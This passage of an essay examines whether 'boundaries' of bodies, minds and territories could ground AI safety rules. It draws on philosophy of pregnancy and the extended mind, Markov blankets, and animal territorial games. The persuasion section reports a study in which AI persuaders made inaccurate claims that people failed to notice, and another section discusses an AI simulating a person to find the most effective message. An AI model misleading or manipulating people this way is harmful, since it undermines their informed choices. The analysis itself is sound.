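Philosophers have mostly treated a foetus as something contained in its mother's body. Kingma quotes a comparison with a tub of yogurt inside a refrigerator. She argues, tentatively, that the foetus of a placental mammal is instead part of the mother, because it meets four criteria that biologists and philosophers commonly use for the parts of an organism:

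- Homeostasis: the embryo implants in the wall of the womb, well inside the region that the mother's body regulates.
- Functional integration: the mother's body supplies oxygen, removes waste and controls temperature for the foetus, and her heart pumps more blood to support it.
- Continuity: the umbilical cord and placenta connect the foetus to the womb, with no membrane separating foetus from mother.
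- Immune tolerance: the mother's immune system does not normally attack the foetus.

Kingma answers the objection that the placenta merely hides the foetus from the immune system by pointing out that a barrier also partly shields the brain, which is still part of the body. She accepts that mother and foetus compete for calcium and iron, but notes that muscles and gut compete for oxygen. Birth ends the relation abruptly on three of the criteria, while functional integration fades more slowly because breastfeeding, for example, continues some of it. She limits the claim to organisms, and says that it does not rule out that the foetus is also an organism or a person, and that no moral conclusion follows from it alone.

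*Behavioral Mereology* (Smithe and Gavranović, 2019) reaches a similar view in a different way. It defines something as part of a system if everything the part does arises from something the whole system does. The paper's example is a baby rabbit, which is part of its mother until birth and then becomes independent.

One good reply to Kingma, *Mereology of pregnancy*, argues that immune tolerance has the wrong logical form to define parthood. If A tolerates B, then B tolerates A, but if a finger is part of a hand, the hand is not part of the finger. And a part of a part is always part of the whole, but A can tolerate B and B can tolerate C without A tolerating C. The essay proposes that mother and foetus overlap, sharing some parts while each has others of its own. Geddes (2022) makes another good reply in *Pregnancy, Parthood and Proper Overlap*, criticising Kingma for not considering this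 possibility. Overlap fits the placenta quite well, since *Mechanisms of Fetal T Cell Tolerance and Immune Regulation* describes it as an organ of both foetal and maternal cells.

The evolutionary criterion favours counting a pregnant female and her foetus as two individuals. Nuño de la Rosa, Pavličev and Etxeberria (2021), in *Pregnant Females as Historical Individuals*, describe the biologist David Haig's conflict hypothesis. A mother's later children may have other fathers, so genes in the present foetus can benefit from taking more of her resources than her own genes favour giving. Nuño de la Rosa and colleagues think this account is incomplete, because mothers and embryos have also evolved to depend on one another. Grose, in *Evolutionary Versus Physiological Individuals*, concludes that there are two individuals by evolutionary criteria and one by physiological and immune criteria.

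Agreeing on how many organisms a pregnancy involves would not settle how the fetus and the mother are related. Finn (2023), in *The Mereotopology of Pregnancy*, notes that there could be two organisms, one part of the other, or one organism containing something that is neither an organism nor part of it. Inferring the relation from the count requires an extra principle, such as that no organism can be part of another organism of the same kind. Finn argues that we need not accept this principle and that it may not apply to pregnancy.

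The dispute is over whether another protected boundary lies inside the woman's skin and, if so, where it runs through the placenta, not over the skin itself. Like the dispute over the farmers' field, it is about placement, but the uncertainty here didn't come from an agreement and searching the records wouldn't resolve it. A learner could know all the physical facts about a pregnancy and still have to choose a criterion for the boundary. An AI could safely put off that choice when protecting the woman from an attacker, but not when a treatment would help her and harm the foetus.

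### Why harm needs a threshold

An AI could locate the boundary of Alice's body perfectly and still be unable to identify what counts as harming her, because things cross her skin and the lining of her lungs all the time. A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* asked whether the carbon dioxide in one person's breath violates another person's boundary, then asked the same about small and large amounts of ethanol. Ethanol from one glass of wine enters the blood by the same route as ethanol from a fatal quantity of vodka, so the location of the gut wall doesn't distinguish the two cases.

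The leakage formula doesn't separate them either, because it counts only what bypasses the boundary, and poison in food goes through it. If the description of the boundary includes what is in Alice's mouth and gut, knowing about the bottle adds no information, so the measured infiltration is zero even though the poison kills her. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* treats viruses in the air as leakage, but they count as leakage only if the description of the nose and lungs is too coarse to include the viruses that land there.

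Bits also measure variation rather than damage. A gas that has the same lethal concentration in every history under consideration contributes zero bits, because the learner gains no information from knowing the concentration, whereas a faint, harmless smell that comes and goes at random may contribute several.

Physiology can supply part of what is missing. A body keeps its acidity and temperature within certain limits, and a dose that pushes them further than the body can correct is harmful whatever anyone thinks. But for many substances the risk rises gradually with the dose, and an amount that is safe for most adults may hurt a child or someone with asthma. Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Somebody also has to choose a limit for music, such as davidad's 80 decibels, because sound enters the ear at any volume.

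With pollution, a safe limit also has to be divided among the polluters. Suppose a lake is safe to drink from as long as it contains less than 10 units of some chemical, and each of 100 factories adds 0.2 units. No factory comes close to the limit, but together they add 20 units. A rule for each factory has to set its share of the 10 units, and nothing about the drinkers' bodies determines what that share should be. For this reason, davidad and Lakin seem right to specify clean air and water separately.

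### Violence, pandemics and cancer

davidad's view that a boundary rule would cover violence and pandemics but not cancer makes sense once one asks where each threat starts. A bullet starts outside its victim and has to cross the skin. A virus has to travel from one person to the next. In both cases there is a time before the crossing when an AI could intervene without entering the victim's body, for instance by disarming the attacker or filtering the air.

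A tumour grows from the patient's own cells, so there may be no boundary crossing for the AI to prevent. Removing the tumour would require the AI to cross the body's boundary, which the rule forbids unless it includes an exception for consent. The immune criterion doesn't solve this problem, because the immune system tolerates some tumours, and under that criterion those tumours are part of the patient rather than intruders.

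The cases don't divide quite as cleanly as davidad's examples suggest. Some cancers begin with tobacco smoke or a virus, which come from outside the body, and an AI could reduce those by limiting exposure. This raises the question of thresholds again. Once a pandemic virus is inside someone, treating that person raises the same difficulty as treating cancer, so the rule covers the spread of the disease better than its cure.

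It also matters whether the rule only restrains the AI or also requires it to stop other people's violations. An AI that only avoids violating people's boundaries itself would not prevent a murder, but one that must prevent murders may have to cross the murderer's boundary. In *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, a discussion of davidad's plan, one participant raised the case of killing Hitler in 1940, and another wondered whether the theory would need to minimise the net number of violations. The second participant disliked how close this was to utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever produces the best total outcome, and left the question open.

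### The ordinary adult body

The body of an adult who isn't pregnant has low but not zero leakage. Over a few seconds, most of what happens in the next room affects Alice's insides only through her skin, senses and lungs. Over a year, food and air replace much of the material in her body, so a learner needs suitable time steps and a good description of what enters. With those, her skin is a much better barrier than any line of the same length drawn across the floor.

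Alice's outline is also close to being a natural latent. If one observer maps it by touch and another with a heat camera, either can recover the outline approximately. Once the outline is known, knowing the errors in one map does little to help predict the errors in the other. The line between the farmers also met these conditions, so convergence alone doesn't show that Alice's boundary is more natural than theirs.

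The erasure test does distinguish them, because the field line would be lost. If everybody forgot anatomy, Alice would still be warm inside her skin and bleed if something cut it. New observers might disagree about her hair, her fillings and the bacteria in her gut, but they would agree about nearly everything else. They could also measure again what alcohol does to her, though they might not choose the same legal limit for driving.

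## Minds

Alice's body would be fairly safe if only light, sound and air ever crossed her skin, but a fraudster could still talk her out of her savings. People who want an AI to protect minds as well as bodies could mean three different boundaries: the physical edge of the system that does Alice's thinking, the limit on what other people can know of her thoughts, and the limit on how they may change them. The last two are separate, because a spy with a brain scanner could learn Alice's plans without changing them, and a propagandist could change them without knowing anything about her in particular.

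### Otto's notebook

Most people would put the physical edge of the mind at the skull, or perhaps at the ends of the nerves. *The extended mind*, by the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998), gives the best-known argument that it can lie further out. Its first example is Tetris, a video game in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Players take about 1,000 milliseconds to turn a shape 90 degrees in their heads but only about 300 to turn it on the screen, including the time to choose the button, and they often do the latter to find out whether the shape fits. Clark and Chalmers argue that if we would call a process thinking when it happened in the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens on a screen.

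Their main example is about belief. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum, reads that it is on 53rd Street and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed this before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory. Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, rejects their conclusion but sets out the argument in seven steps:

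1. The notes in Otto's notebook play the same causal role in explaining what he does as the stored beliefs in his brain.
2. The stored beliefs in his brain are mental states of his.
3. Anything that plays the same causal role as a person's mental state is itself a mental state of that person.
4. So the notes are mental states of Otto's.
5. Anything that contains some of a person's mental states is part of that person's mind.
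6. So the notebook is part of Otto's mind.
7. So the mind extends into the world.

Clark and Chalmers don't think every notebook is part of its owner's mind. Otto rarely acts without consulting his, finds information in it easily, trusts that information automatically, and wrote it down because he had consciously accepted it. They are unsure whether a belief needs that last feature. A guidebook he consulted once would be a much weaker case.

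Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, reply that this confuses being connected to a thinker with being part of one. The nerve cells that lead to a muscle make it contract, but they are not part of the muscle. Even if Otto relies on his notebook, one would still have to show that the right kind of process goes on in it. They propose that thinking must involve representations whose meaning doesn't come from social convention. The ink marks "53rd Street" get their meaning from how people use them, but no convention gives a pattern of firing in Inga's neurons its meaning.

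This makes it hard to accept both steps 1 and 3. If "the same causal role" means only that the information leads Otto to 53rd Street, step 1 is plausible, but step 3 then counts anything a person relies on closely enough as part of the mind. If it means the same kind of internal process, step 3 is plausible, but step 1 looks false, because a brain doesn't store memories the way paper holds ink. Clark answers that scientists might still find a level of description, such as the storage and retrieval of information, at which brains and paper work alike. Adams and Aizawa point out that DVD players also process information, but so differently from brains that they can't recognise a face.

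Adams and Aizawa (2001) admit in *The bounds of cognition* that their position has a gap, because psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive. They accept that thinking could extend beyond the head, and argue only that nobody has made the case that it now does. An implant that worked like the neurons it replaced might extend thinking in this way.

Gertler attacks step 2 instead. Otto's notebook affects what he does only by giving him a current belief, so if he misread his handwriting he would walk to the wrong street. The same is true of Inga's memory, so Gertler concludes that only thoughts and sensations that are occurring now belong to the mind in the strict sense. She also imagines that Otto shares the notebook with a twin, Ingo, who trusts it just as much. On Clark and Chalmers's view, the brothers' minds would overlap, and neither would have special access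 to his own beliefs.

Rules for how an AI should treat minds depend heavily on where a mind's boundary is drawn. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with their person, so altering a line in the notebook Otto uses as his memory could be closer to altering his brain than to damaging his property. On Gertler's view, erasing a sleeping man's memories would change nothing that is strictly part of his mind. She offers this as an account of the self, and it would work very badly as a rule about harm because it would not count the erasure as damage to his mind.

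Measuring leakage doesn't settle where Otto's mind ends. If the boundary is his skin, the notes reach him through his eyes, so nothing bypasses it. If the boundary also encloses the notebook, the surfaces of the pages are part of it, and a forger's pen has to act on them first. But a learner could discover that Otto gets lost without his notebook, which is a good reason to protect it whether or not it is part of his mind.

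### Blankets in models and borders in the world

Some researchers have hoped that Markov blankets could locate the edge of the mind without a theory of thinking. Much of this work is based on the free energy principle, a mathematical framework for living systems that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) object that a blanket in a model is not necessarily a boundary in the world. They compare such a blanket to a contour line, which helps people read a map but can't be found on the hillside.

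Their best example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor taps a patient's tendon with a hammer, which makes neurons in the spinal cord fire, and the leg kicks. A command from the patient's brain can fire the same neurons. In a network model of causes and effects, the blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and any other direct causes of those effects. The hammer and the brain's command both cause the neurons to fire, so the hammer is part of the blanket around the command. This makes statistical sense, because if you know the neurons fired, learning that the hammer struck makes it less likely that the patient meant to kick. But nobody thinks the hammer is part of the patient's boundary.

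The blanket also depends on how detailed the model is. A finer model would put the tendon and a sensory nerve between the hammer and the spinal cord, and a signal in the nerve would then replace the hammer in the blanket. Modellers could keep adding detail until the nearest cause was a chemical at the last synapse. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that finding real boundaries this way requires philosophical premises that the mathematics doesn't supply.

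Critch's measure of leakage avoids the problem with the hammer because it only involves predicting forwards in time, not inferring what made the neurons fire. But if its time steps are long enough for the signal from the tap to reach the spinal cord within one step, the hammer will seem to have bypassed the skin.

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) reply in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* that treating blankets as useful tools and treating them as real are two ends of a continuum. This seems right for skin, since many reasonable models of a body would put a boundary in about the same place. It helps less with minds, because a reasonable model of Otto could put his notebook inside or outside the boundary of his mind.

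### Split brains and joined brains

Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. In classic experiments on these patients, a researcher flashes the word "key" to the left of where the patient is looking, so that only the right half of the brain receives it. Speech usually depends on the left half, so the patient reports seeing nothing. But the patient's left hand, which the right half controls, can pick out a key from other objects by touch.

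A split-brain patient seems to have two minds if we count by the flow of information, but only one if we count by behavior, because outside the laboratory these patients mostly behave as a single person would. Some can also report, in words or with either hand, that something has appeared anywhere in view. The two hemispheres still share the lower parts of the brain, and each can notice what the other makes the body do. A learner could know all of this and still need a criterion for counting the minds. An AI could protect the patient's body without such a criterion, but asking for the patient's consent is harder, since a spoken answer may come mainly from one hemisphere.

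The Canadian twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in 2006, are conjoined at the head, and a bridge of tissue connects their thalami, the regions that relay signals from the senses. Their family and doctors have reported that each can sense some of what the other sees or feels, though there has been little formal testing. They are plainly two people, with different tastes and tempers, but a lot of information would leak through a boundary around Krista's brain unless the bridge were counted as one of her sense organs.

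If the reports are right, the twins are also a problem for Gertler. Excluding stored beliefs from the mind removes the overlap between Otto and Ingo, but it doesn't help if two people share a sensation while it is happening. Each twin may instead have a separate sensation with a common cause, and we can't tell from the anatomy alone whether there is one sensation or two.

These cases are very rare. In nearly everyone else, most of the machinery of thought is in one skull. It is densely connected inside, and little reaches it from outside except through the senses and the blood. A capable learner would probably discover this without being taught, so the physical edge of an ordinary mind has a good causal basis, even if its exact location is uncertain.

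### What others can know

A person's thoughts are partly private, but how private depends on who is trying to learn them. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad suggested using boundaries to identify the humans in a world and then treating them as players in a cooperative game. The AI would treat them as players even if it could model them so well that it more naturally saw them as NPCs, the scripted characters in a video game. Lakin answered that other agents are sovereign from your perspective only to the extent that you lack information about their internal state. He wrote that "the boundaries abstraction falls apart" if you have a detailed scan of someone's brain and can simulate it.

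Suppose Alice is about to choose one of 16 restaurants. A stranger who thinks them all equally likely has 4 bits of uncertainty about her choice. Her brother knows that she likes only two of them, and likes those equally, so he has 1 bit. Someone who could accurately simulate her brain and everything she is about to see would have none. Alice is the same in each case, so her opacity depends on the observer as well as on her.

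A Markov blanket doesn't guarantee that a mind is hidden from outsiders. It requires only that what they learn about the inside reaches them through the boundary, so a face that showed every thought would meet the requirement. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* treats mind-reading as exfiltration, and notes that people's brain waves spread into the fields around them. A device that picks up those waves exploits a leak, but an observer can also work out Alice's plans without one, from what she says and does.

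If an AI's duty to respect people depended on their being opaque to it, that duty would weaken as the AI became more capable. Supporters of natural abstractions generally expect more capable learners to converge on the same concepts, but here the boundary would disappear for a learner as it became more capable. davidad's suggestion avoids this problem by establishing who counts as a player before considering how well the AI can predict them.

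Lakin is still right that a person who can be simulated has lost something. The simulator could try a thousand messages on the simulated Alice and send the real Alice the one that worked best, so losing her opacity would also make her easier to influence.

### Persuasion and manipulation

*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* counts mind control as a violation of a person's informational boundary. People want to take in information and then decide what to do with it, rather than have their environment control them directly. This account works well for a chip that stimulates someone's neurons, but most attempts to change people's minds go through their eyes and ears.

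Suppose a host tells Alice that her last train leaves at nine. This may be true, or the last train may leave at eleven and the host may be lying to get her out of the house. Either way, she hears the same words, has the same thoughts and puts on her coat. The two cases differ in the timetable and the host's intentions, so nobody could tell them apart by measuring what crosses Alice's boundary or even by scanning her brain, and the infiltration is zero in both.

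A commenter on the explainer made a similar point about security, saying it doesn't help much to know that an attacker can hijack you only through the expected channel. The commenter thought that if a superintelligent environment didn't filter its messages for safety, the only responsible choice might be to take in nothing for a very long time. Doing so would block teachers and friends as well as manipulators.

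Philosophers have proposed several other ways to separate manipulation from fair persuasion. Some hold that manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning. This fits a subliminal image, and it refers to something inside the target that a learner could investigate, for example by checking whether her new belief would respond to evidence against it. But it doesn't fit the lie about the train, which works through Alice's reasoning without impairing it. It also fails to separate manipulation from a smile or the smell of fresh bread, which can influence people without any reasoning but are usually innocent.

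Accounts based on deception fit the train case better. On these accounts, a manipulator tries to make the target believe something false or make some other mistake. They don't easily cover a man who gets his way by truthfully reminding his sister every day how much she owes him. They also make the boundary depend on what the speaker believes and intends, which the listener usually can't see.

On a consent account, influence is acceptable if the target agreed to it, or would have agreed if she had understood how it worked. This explains why a conjuror may deceive an audience that bought tickets to be deceived. But people can't approve every argument before they hear it, and a manipulator can also obtain consent through manipulation. In one of Gertler's examples, Elsa hands control of her thoughts to a demon she mistakenly believes is virtuous. Gertler uses the case against Clark and Chalmers,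 since the demon seems to meet their conditions for being part of Elsa's mind. The case is equally awkward for a rule that treats a person's agreement as sufficient.

### When AI systems compete with human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders, using only ordinary text, in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved people compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems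 moved them.

| Human persuaders | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then spent about eight more hours with a coaching tool, which could show them what the AI would have written in their place. When they came back, the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

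The AI systems' speed and longer replies seem to explain most of their lead. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims they made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

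The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, so the AI might not do as well against a friend or a family doctor.

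Whether the AI manipulated anyone depends on the account of manipulation. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants mostly failed to notice the inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. But a false claim is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false, and it isn't obvious how to apply that condition to a language model.

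It is also unclear whether the AI bypassed anyone's reasoning. Participants may have weighed each claim, or they may have taken the number of claims as a sign that the case was strong, and the data don't distinguish these. Long, fast messages may have left people less time to think of objections. If so, the AI's effect might fade faster than the humans', but Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that it did. Participants had consented to take part and could leave after the second exchange, but the researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

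An AI could follow a limit on words per minute without judging anyone's motives. Somebody would have to choose the number, as with davidad's limit of 80 decibels, and the limit would slow down honest teaching as much as propaganda. It also wouldn't stop a short lie. Any learner that has to predict people will probably find it useful to distinguish informing someone from tricking them, since people who discover a trick tend to react badly. But how much pressure or one-sidedness is fair depends on what people expect of one another, which differs between a courtroom, a market stall and a marriage.

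### Chile's ruling on brain data

A 2021 amendment to Chile's constitution requires the law to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. The amendment is part of a wider movement for "neurorights", meaning rights to mental privacy and integrity against technology that can read or alter brain activity. In August 2023 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the amendment. He had bought a headset from the American company Emotiv that records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, and the company had stored his recordings. Emotiv argued that he had accepted its terms, but the court found that the company had violated his rights to psychological integrity and privacy, and ordered it to delete his data.

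This protects information because of where it came from. Emotiv had to delete the recordings whether or not anyone could read thoughts from them, so the protection doesn't weaken as decoding methods improve. It also covers a case that a rule against breaking the skin would miss, since the headset only picks up signals that leave the head on their own.

The ruling did not concern persuasion, and a company that changed Girardi's mind by sending him text would not have recorded any brain activity. Even for mental privacy, the law has to define which information counts as coming from the brain, because everything a person says or types comes from there. A court that took "coming from the brain" literally would have to protect every email as brain data.

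## Possession and territory among animals

Girardi could recover control of his brain data because he had a constitution and a court to rely on. Animals have neither, but many settle in a place, chase off others of their species and usually keep the place. If something like possession exists among butterflies and fish, the idea that things have holders can't depend entirely on law or language.

*From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior* (Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell, 2006) lists species from sea urchins to mammals in which the animal that arrived first tends to win disputes over a place. Biologists call this the prior-residence effect. Only one of the several explanations for it involves a convention.

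### Hawks, Doves and owners

Suppose two equally strong animals want the same territory. Each can play Hawk, fighting until it wins or gets hurt, or Dove, retreating if the other attacks. Winning the territory adds 4 units of reproductive success, and losing a fight subtracts 6. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning, so each averages ½ × 4 − ½ × 6 = −1. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets 4 and the Dove gets 0. When two Doves meet, chance decides which gets the territory, so each averages 2.

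A population of Doves can't last, because a single Hawk among them gets 4 per contest while they get 2. A population of Hawks can't last either, because each gets −1 while a single Dove among them gets 0. If the animals have no other information to act on, the population settles at a mix in which they play Hawk two thirds of the time. Hawk then averages ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 4 = ⅔, and Dove averages ⅔ × 0 + ⅓ × 2 = ⅔, so neither does better.

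Now suppose both animals can tell which of them was there first. In 1976 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker analysed what they called the Bourgeois strategy, which is to play Hawk as the owner and Dove as the intruder. If each animal is the owner in half of its contests, then against a Bourgeois opponent:

- a Bourgeois player gets 4 as owner and 0 as intruder, for an average of 2;
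- a Hawk gets 4 as owner but has to fight as intruder, for an average of ½ × 4 + ½ × (−1) = 1.5;
- a Dove gets 2 as owner, because both animals hold back, and 0 as intruder, for an average of 1.

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly every animal follows it, a rare alternative can't spread. Bourgeois is stable here because it earns 2 against Bourgeois opponents, while Hawk earns 1.5 and Dove earns 1. When all the animals play Bourgeois, none get hurt, and they earn three times as much as in the mixed population. If the territory is worth V to an animal and losing a fight reduces its payoff by C, a Hawk earns ¾V − ¼C against Bourgeois opponents, who earn ½V against each other. Bourgeois is therefore stable only if C is greater than V, meaning that an injury does more harm than the territory is worth.

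This calculation does not depend on what "owner" and "intruder" mean. Kokko and colleagues note that a rule under which whichever animal faces the sun backs down would settle contests equally well. The reverse of Bourgeois, in which owners yield and intruders fight, would too. The table gives the average payoff to the strategy in each row against the strategy in each column.

| | Hawk | Dove | Bourgeois | Reverse rule |
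|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bourgeois | −0.5 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Reverse rule | −0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 |

In a population that follows the reverse rule, each animal earns 2, while a lone Hawk would earn 1.5 and a lone Dove 1, as before. A lone Bourgeois animal does worst. It fights intruders that also fight and holds back from owners that also hold back, so it averages ½ × (−1) + ½ × 2 = 0.5. The reverse rule is therefore as stable as Bourgeois.

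Both rules are correlated equilibria, in which each player follows a shared signal because that is its best choice if the others follow it too. The game explains why animals might use the order of arrival to avoid fights, but not why the first to arrive should win.

### The speckled wood butterfly

In the summer of 1976, Nick Davies spent five weeks watching speckled wood butterflies in Wytham Woods, near Oxford. Some males perched in patches of sunlight on the woodland floor, while others patrolled the canopy. When a second male flew into an occupied patch, the two spiralled upwards together for a few seconds, and then the intruder left. Davies said in an interview, *Revisiting Davies 1978* (Sridhar 2018), that he hadn't known of Maynard Smith and Parker's work when he began the study.

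Davies first tested whether the owners were keeping other males out by catching the owners in a net. In every case, a newcomer took over the empty sunspot and defended it. Sunspots are valuable to males because females fly through them. In *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly* (2007), Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues later let virgin females choose between two males in a large enclosure with one sunspot. The male that held the sunspot got about twice as many matings as the other.

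When Davies then released the original owners, the newcomer kept the sunspot every time, even after only a minute or two in possession. Davies had expected the original owners to win their sunspots back, since some had held them for hours. To check whether captivity had weakened them, he also released some original owners while their sunspots were still empty, and these quickly settled in again.

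In five cases he slipped a second male into an occupied sunspot without the owner noticing. When the two males eventually met, they fought much more intensely than usual. The Bourgeois strategy predicts this if both males have been in the sunspot long enough to act as owners. It is also a small version of the erasure test, because the males could no longer use the order of arrival to settle which of them should retreat.

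The experiment became the standard example of a convention among animals, but later work has not supported it. Takeuchi (2016), in *Agonistic display or courtship behavior*, reports that in two later studies of the same species, an owner that left its sunspot for a while could retake it from a newcomer. In one of these studies, *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly*, Wickman and Wiklund (1983) also filmed the males' encounters. These lasted 50 and 85 seconds on average on the first two days, which is long for a contest settled by convention.

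Stutt and Willmer proposed in 1998 that the hotter male wins, because a male in a sunspot warms up and flies better. The male in Davies's net would have cooled down. Davies told Sridhar that this was a good idea, but that he had thought it unlikely because the canopy males were in warm sunshine too.

Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, tested both explanations in experiments on two physically different populations of speckled woods and concluded that neither body heat nor an arbitrary rule about residency settles the contests. Their results suggest that more aggressive males tend to become residents, and that each win makes the next more likely. They add that truly arbitrary settlement of contests may be rare or non-existent in the wild.

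Davies now accepts much of this. He told Sridhar that he had been too quick to accept the arbitrary rule, and that owners and intruders usually do differ in fighting ability. He still thinks the intruders in his wood gave up quickly because sunspots were plentiful that summer and most canopy males eventually got one, so none was worth a serious fight. He also regretted not checking whether the coloured spots he painted on the butterflies affected who won, which they may have. *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies* describes an experiment by Kaiser and colleagues in which speckled wood males with an artificial red spot were more likely to win than males with a green one.

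Takeuchi doubts that the butterflies are fighting over territory. They have no weapons, and there is little evidence that a male can tell the sex of another speckled wood in flight. He suggests that each male chases the other hoping it is a receptive female, and that one leaves when this begins to look unlikely. Males that have been in a place longer may chase for longer because they have learned that the place is safe. If this is right, one male still ends up with the sunspot, but not because the other yielded to an owner.

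### Stronger owners and keener owners

Owners may also win for simpler reasons in animals other than butterflies. Strong animals may win territories and then keep them, so the average owner is stronger than the average intruder. The place may also be worth more to the owner, who therefore fights harder for it.

Krebs (1982), in *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*, found good evidence for the second explanation. He removed pairs of great tits from their territories, let other pairs move in, and then released the original pairs. The longer the replacements had been there, the more likely they were to win, and after several days they won 90% of the time. If current possession settled these contests, the replacements would have had the advantage from the beginning. Their strength probably didn't change much over those days, but the territory may have become more valuable to them.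 Krebs suggests that a new arrival has to spend more effort defending its territory until the neighbours are used to it.

The fights were also longest at intermediate replacement times. This makes sense if the original pair always values the territory highly, while its value to the replacements rises until it clearly exceeds its value to the original pair. At intermediate times, both pairs would have strong reasons to fight.

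*The Decision to Fight or Flee* describes laboratory experiments in which previously submissive male crickets became highly aggressive after taking possession of an artificial shelter, and often beat an aggressive intruder. The effect was detectable after 2 minutes in the shelter and strongest after 15. It had declined 15 minutes after the experimenters removed the shelter.

Several causes can also combine to decide who wins a contest. In *The Effects of Residency and Body Size on Contest Initiation and Outcome*, Umbers, Osborne and Keogh (2012) varied the relative size of tawny dragon lizards and which of them was the resident. Size, residency and starting the fight all affected who won, and residency was the best predictor of who started it. In *Game theory in biology*, Leimar and McNamara (2023) reviewed fifty years of research and concluded that owners usually win mainly because they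 are stronger or more motivated.

Why owners win affects what a learner would find. If owners win only because they are strong, "owner" is a rough substitute for "stronger animal", and a learner that could measure strength directly would not need the concept. If owners win because a place becomes more valuable to whoever has been there longer, the learner needs to track who has been where and for how long. If intruders follow a convention, who arrived first matters even when strength and value are equal.

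### Why owners so rarely yield

The simple game predicts that the reverse rule will be as common as Bourgeois. Kokko and colleagues know of only two species in which residents systematically retreat from intruders: the social spider *Oecobius civitas* and the goldeye, a fish observed in captivity. They note that other researchers have questioned the spider case.

Under a rule that owners must yield, every new arrival displaces the last one, so no animal stays long enough to breed. Maynard Smith had made this point, but the payoffs above leave it out, because they fix the value of a territory at 4 however often its owner changes. Kokko and colleagues built a model in which the value of a territory and the losses from fighting depend on what the rest of the population does.

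Their population consists of owners, who breed, and floaters, who have no territory. An owner defends with probability x when a floater arrives, and a floater attacks with probability y. If only one of them is willing to fight, it gets the territory. If both are, they fight, and the loser dies with probability δ. Each floater inspects ν occupied territories per unit of time. Owners and floaters also die of other causes, at rates μₜ and μ_f. When births and deaths balance, the number of floaters per territory is

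n = (1 − μₜ) / (μ_f + νxyδ).

The last term in the denominator represents deaths from fighting. In one of their examples, μₜ = μ_f = 0.5, ν = 10 and δ = 0.5. If floaters never attack, n = 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, so there is one floater for each territory. If everybody always fights, n = 0.5 / 5.5, or one floater for every eleven territories. With fewer competitors and more owners dying, a floater that stays out of fights finds vacant territories about 16 times as fast as in the peaceful population.

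As floaters become more aggressive, more of them die, and each floater does better to wait for a vacancy. But as owners become more aggressive, fewer floaters are left to challenge them, so each territory is safer and more worth defending. Rising aggression therefore gives owners more reason to fight and floaters less, whereas the two roles are interchangeable in the simple game.

In this model, the reverse rule is stable whenever full respect for owners is. But a population that starts with all its members fighting rarely evolves it. Kokko and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of values for the death rates, the danger of fighting and the rate of inspection, and started each population this way. Full or partial respect for owners evolved in 592 cases, fighting continued in 398, and the reverse rule evolved in only 10. In those 10, owners died from causes other than fighting at an average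 of 44 times the rate of floaters, which seems very unlikely in a real species.

All the animals in these 1,000 populations were equally strong, so owners can win without being stronger, although being stronger helps. In a separate pair of simulations, floaters challenged owners in about 40% of encounters when all animals were equally strong, and in about 23% when half were born strong and strong animals always beat weak ones. By then, 94% of owners in the second simulation were strong, compared with 48% of floaters.

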